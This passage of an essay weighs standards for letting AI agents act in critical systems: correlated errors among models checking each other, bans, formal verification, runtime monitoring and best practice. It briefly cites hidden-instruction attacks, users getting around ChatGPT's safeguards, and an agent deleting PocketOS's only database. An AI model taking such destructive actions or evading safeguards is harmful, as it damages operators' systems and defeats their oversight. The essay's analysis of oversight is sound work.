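When an organisation ignores a safety rule and gets away with it, its people can come to regard the breach as normal. Sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the term "normalisation of deviance" for this process, which some partly blame for the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, Willison (2025) discusses an essay by Johann Rehberger that applies the idea to AI. Willison worries that people will ignore attacks that use hidden instructions until one causes serious economic harm.

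An uneventful period is poor evidence that a precaution was unnecessary. If dropping a check raised the yearly chance of a disaster from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, the company would still have a 95% chance of going five years without one, and by then everyone might have forgotten why the check existed.

The fall in human review that He and colleagues recorded could be an example, since the number of unread changes grew while the revert rate stayed reassuring. It could also have been a sensible decision if the company had tested its automated reviewers and found them good enough. Every efficiency improvement means dropping some precaution, so the objection applies only when a company drops one without evidence. He and colleagues advise companies to decide in advance which changes may skip human review, and to monitor which code people no longer read. Putting the limit in writing makes later breaches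 visible.

### Models that fail together

An operator might try to meet a strict threshold by having several AI agents check one another, but agents built on the same model add little. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) tested groups of ten agents on 50 questions. The correlation between the errors of same-model agents, ρ, was about 0.68. The number of independent forecasters they are worth is

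N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ] = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.68) ≈ 1.4

The ten agents together were right 67.6% of the time, slightly less often than a single agent at 70.2%.

Buying models from different companies helps less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that, on one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different providers. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment with twelve models and 224 programming problems. A majority vote among programs from five models achieved less than half of the reliability gain that independent errors would have allowed.

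In a safeguard that Google already uses, Papapanagiotou and colleagues require the agent that writes code to be isolated from the agent that writes its tests. This stops one agent from passing its assumptions to the other, but two agents running on the same model would still share that model's weaknesses.

Defenders of "safe enough" can point out that less than half of the gain is still a gain, and that human programmers also make the same mistakes as each other. Operators may be able to choose better combinations of models. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compares the underlying patterns in models' output and reports that these predict which models will fail together. When those patterns were held roughly constant, choosing models whose answers differed in meaning did not reduce shared failures.

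The more serious difference between people and models is that thousands of companies can run the same model at once. That makes a supplier's limit on total losses more important, but it isn't a reason to give up limits.

### Losses to rule out in advance

Some people hold that certain losses, such as the destruction of every patient's records, are unacceptable at any probability. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a rule of this kind in aviation, under which no single fault may lead to a catastrophic failure, however unlikely the fault. Google applies similar reasoning to its agents' tools. Papapanagiotou and colleagues write that a tool must be unable to take down production by itself, whether a person or an agent calls it. An interface that deletes a company's only database on one request, as happened at PocketOS, would break such a rule.

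Engineers can check such a rule without knowing an agent's error rate, but the loss is still possible because two faults can coincide. A literal ban on any chance of losing the records would also forbid human administrators from managing them. Someone must also decide which losses are bad enough to justify the rule.

### Proof, bans and best practice

Critics of "safe enough" can propose a different standard. The example of the hospital's agent illustrates what each standard would allow. The agent restarts the six servers of an appointment system that needs at least four running.

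| Standard | What the agent may do | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Risk threshold | Restart servers alone, once the hospital has shown that harmful restarts are rare enough | How many missed appointments are tolerable |
| Proof of safety | Make any restart that software can prove will leave four servers running | Whether four is enough, and whether the description of the system is accurate |
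| Ban on write actions | Read the logs and advise an engineer | Whether slower repairs are a price worth paying |
| Best available practice | Restart servers alone in minor incidents, and with approval in critical ones | Which incidents are minor, and whether the remaining risk is tolerable |

Dalrymple and colleagues call their version of proof "guaranteed safe" AI. This approach has three parts: a mathematical model of the world the AI acts on, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks the AI against both. They argue that testing alone is inadequate for critical uses. For example, OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safety measures within a day of its release.

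In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that this only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches the real world. If two of the hospital's servers share a disk and the model leaves that out, restarting one could stop both, and the proof would still be formally correct. Dalrymple and colleagues partly anticipate this by asking for models that overestimate the possible effects where feasible, but nobody can overestimate an effect they haven't thought of. Bloomfield and Rushby make the related criticism that the proposal covers only three of the eight steps in engineering a critical system, and leaves out hazard analysis and requirements validation, which are among the hardest.

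In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson doubted that formal proof would soon give strong guarantees against major AI threats. Better tools could overcome some practical obstacles, but they wouldn't answer Hatfield-Dodds's objection. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, found that software can translate a plain-language rule into valid formal notation but often gets the meaning wrong. Only runtime monitoring, which checks an agent's actions as it works, had been demonstrated in production, and its guarantees cover one or a few steps. Such monitoring is still useful for enforcing the hospital's four-server rule.

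ARIA, a British research agency that funds work on guaranteed safety, cancelled the selection for one planned strand of its programme and widened another into a general toolkit for mathematical assurance (ARIA, 2025). *Safeguarded AI* names cybersecurity and microelectronics as likely first applications. Engineers can describe a chip far more exactly than a working hospital, so proof is a more realistic goal for chips.

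Even with a perfect proof, people would still have to decide what risk is tolerable. Dalrymple and colleagues write that the specification should encode society's risk criteria, ideally chosen through collective deliberation. A guarantee may also be an upper limit on the probability of harm, and people would have to choose that limit.

A ban doesn't require estimating a failure rate, and inspectors can easily check compliance. The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay cites Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which forbids certain uses outright, but not running infrastructure. CISA and its partners advise against letting language models make safety decisions in industrial plants, which comes close to a ban but isn't binding. At the hospital, a ban on write actions would prevent the agent from restarting servers wrongly but not from giving wrong advice, and some outages would last longer. A ban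 makes most sense where the agent adds little and the harm would be permanent. For example, the hospital could forbid the agent to delete patient records but still let it restart servers.

Under a standard of best available practice, the hospital would do what the most careful operators do, which is helpful when nobody can demonstrate a failure rate. But the practice changes quickly. In slides for a reliability engineering conference, Papapanagiotou (2025) proposed that any change by an agent should need a preview, a stated reason and a person's confirmation. Under the approach in Google's 2026 white paper, AI Operator can act alone on minor incidents. An agent that followed the newer practice would violate the older one, and neither document gives a rate of harmful actions that would justify the difference.

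The best available practice may also not be good enough. Many builders of the bridges that collapsed in the 1870s may well have followed the best practice of their time. A hospital that copies Google's controls would still have to estimate how many patients could miss treatment and decide whether to accept that risk.
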